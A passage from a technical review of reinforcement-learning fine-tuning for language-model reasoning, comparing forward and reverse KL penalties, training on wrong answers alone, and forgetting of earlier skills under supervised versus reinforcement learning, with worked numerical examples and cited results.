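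He and colleagues used two penalties, one for moving away from the original model and one for moving away from the current policy at each update. They reversed the direction of only the second. Forward KL gave steadier training than reverse KL but a lower final reward across three seeds, which they attribute to excessive caution. The experiment does not test whether forward KL preserves variety, because a judge's average score does not measure how many different good answers the model can give.

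Both experiments also estimate forward KL from text the current model generates. A word that the original model used often but the current one now almost never uses will rarely appear in that text, so the estimate will usually miss the drop that forward KL is supposed to penalise. *The Choice of Divergence* instead treats the penalty as rehearsal of what the model could already do. It reports better pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on mathematics and database queries. It names reverse KL as a primary cause of lost variety, but reverse KL can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall in training with no KL penalty.

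Huang, Xu and colleagues had the narrower aim of preserving words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which are often improbable but can start a new line of reasoning. GRPO makes these words less likely whenever they appear in a failed answer, and over time the model stops using them as tentative alternatives. To prevent this, their method copies the current next-word probabilities, removes words less than 2 per cent as likely as the top choice, and rescales the rest. It then applies a KL penalty relative to this copy, but only at improbable words that survived the filter and appeared in failed answers.

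Forward KL suits this purpose because it penalises the model for dropping a protected word. Reverse KL would penalise the model for using any word the filter removed, forcing it to imitate a rough guide too strictly. The method averaged 60.2 per cent on five maths benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. Simply rewarding randomness lowered GRPO's average to 50.4, because it also encouraged irrelevant words.

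The best direction of KL therefore depends on what the reference distribution is and what the penalty is for. Forward KL has a clear advantage when the reference is a rough list of options to keep open, but reverse KL can work better when the reference is a good policy and the aim is the highest reward. Studies are also hard to compare because researchers often change the direction of KL together with how they estimate it and how they correct for older data, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

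### Training on wrong answers alone

Rewarding a correct answer takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct answers, whereas penalising a wrong answer frees probability for the alternatives. Suppose a model gives a wrong next word a probability of 0.5 and two suitable words 0.3 and 0.2. If training cuts the wrong word to 0.2 and the other two keep their proportions, they rise to 0.48 and 0.32. Rewarding the first suitable word until it reaches 0.8, with the other words shrinking again in proportion, would cut the second to about 0.06.

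*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen models on maths problems, only rewarding correct answers in some runs and only penalising wrong ones in others. Rewarding correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$. Penalising wrong answers improved pass@k over the base model across the range up to $k = 256$, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Using both kinds of answer but giving the correct ones less weight also worked well.

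The model wrote new answers throughout, so these results do not remove the risk of collapse that comes with a fixed set of failures.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses them as negative examples. However, plausible wrong answers also contain more good steps, and penalising the whole answer would suppress those steps along with the mistake.

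### Forgetting earlier skills

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on language and robot models. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

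Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to reach one close to what it already does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time, another 1 per cent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Two kinds of training could make it always right. Reinforcing its own correct answers in their original proportions would move it by $\log(1/0.31)$, or 1.2 nats of reverse KL, while fine-tuning it on only the rarer answer would move it by $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

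On this account, the source of the answers matters more than whether the training method is called supervised or reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh answers, so their results don't show that offline reinforcement learning would have the same advantage. But they suggest that developers with a fixed dataset should prefer good answers to which the model already gives a fairly high probability.

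Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, studied what happens when the two kinds of training follow each other. They taught models a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in a second test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The table gives success rates under the changed rule:

| Model | Best point during supervised fine-tuning | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
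|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Performance under the original rule kept improving throughout supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline under the changed rule. Reinforcement learning then restored about three-quarters of the performance Llama had lost and all of what Qwen had lost, but slightly lowered performance under the original rule. It could not restore the lost performance after severe overfitting. The changed card game tests whether a skill transfers to a new rule, which is not quite the same as testing whether a model remembers an unrelated skill.

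Measurements inside a model fit the same pattern. Jha and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of a network's internal channels are essential for producing ordinary text. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning changed which channels were essential more than GRPO did. But *The Choice of Divergence* reports that reinforcement learning with the usual reverse-KL penalty also makes models forget earlier skills, and that rehearsal with forward KL reduces the drop in performance on tasks outside the training domain.
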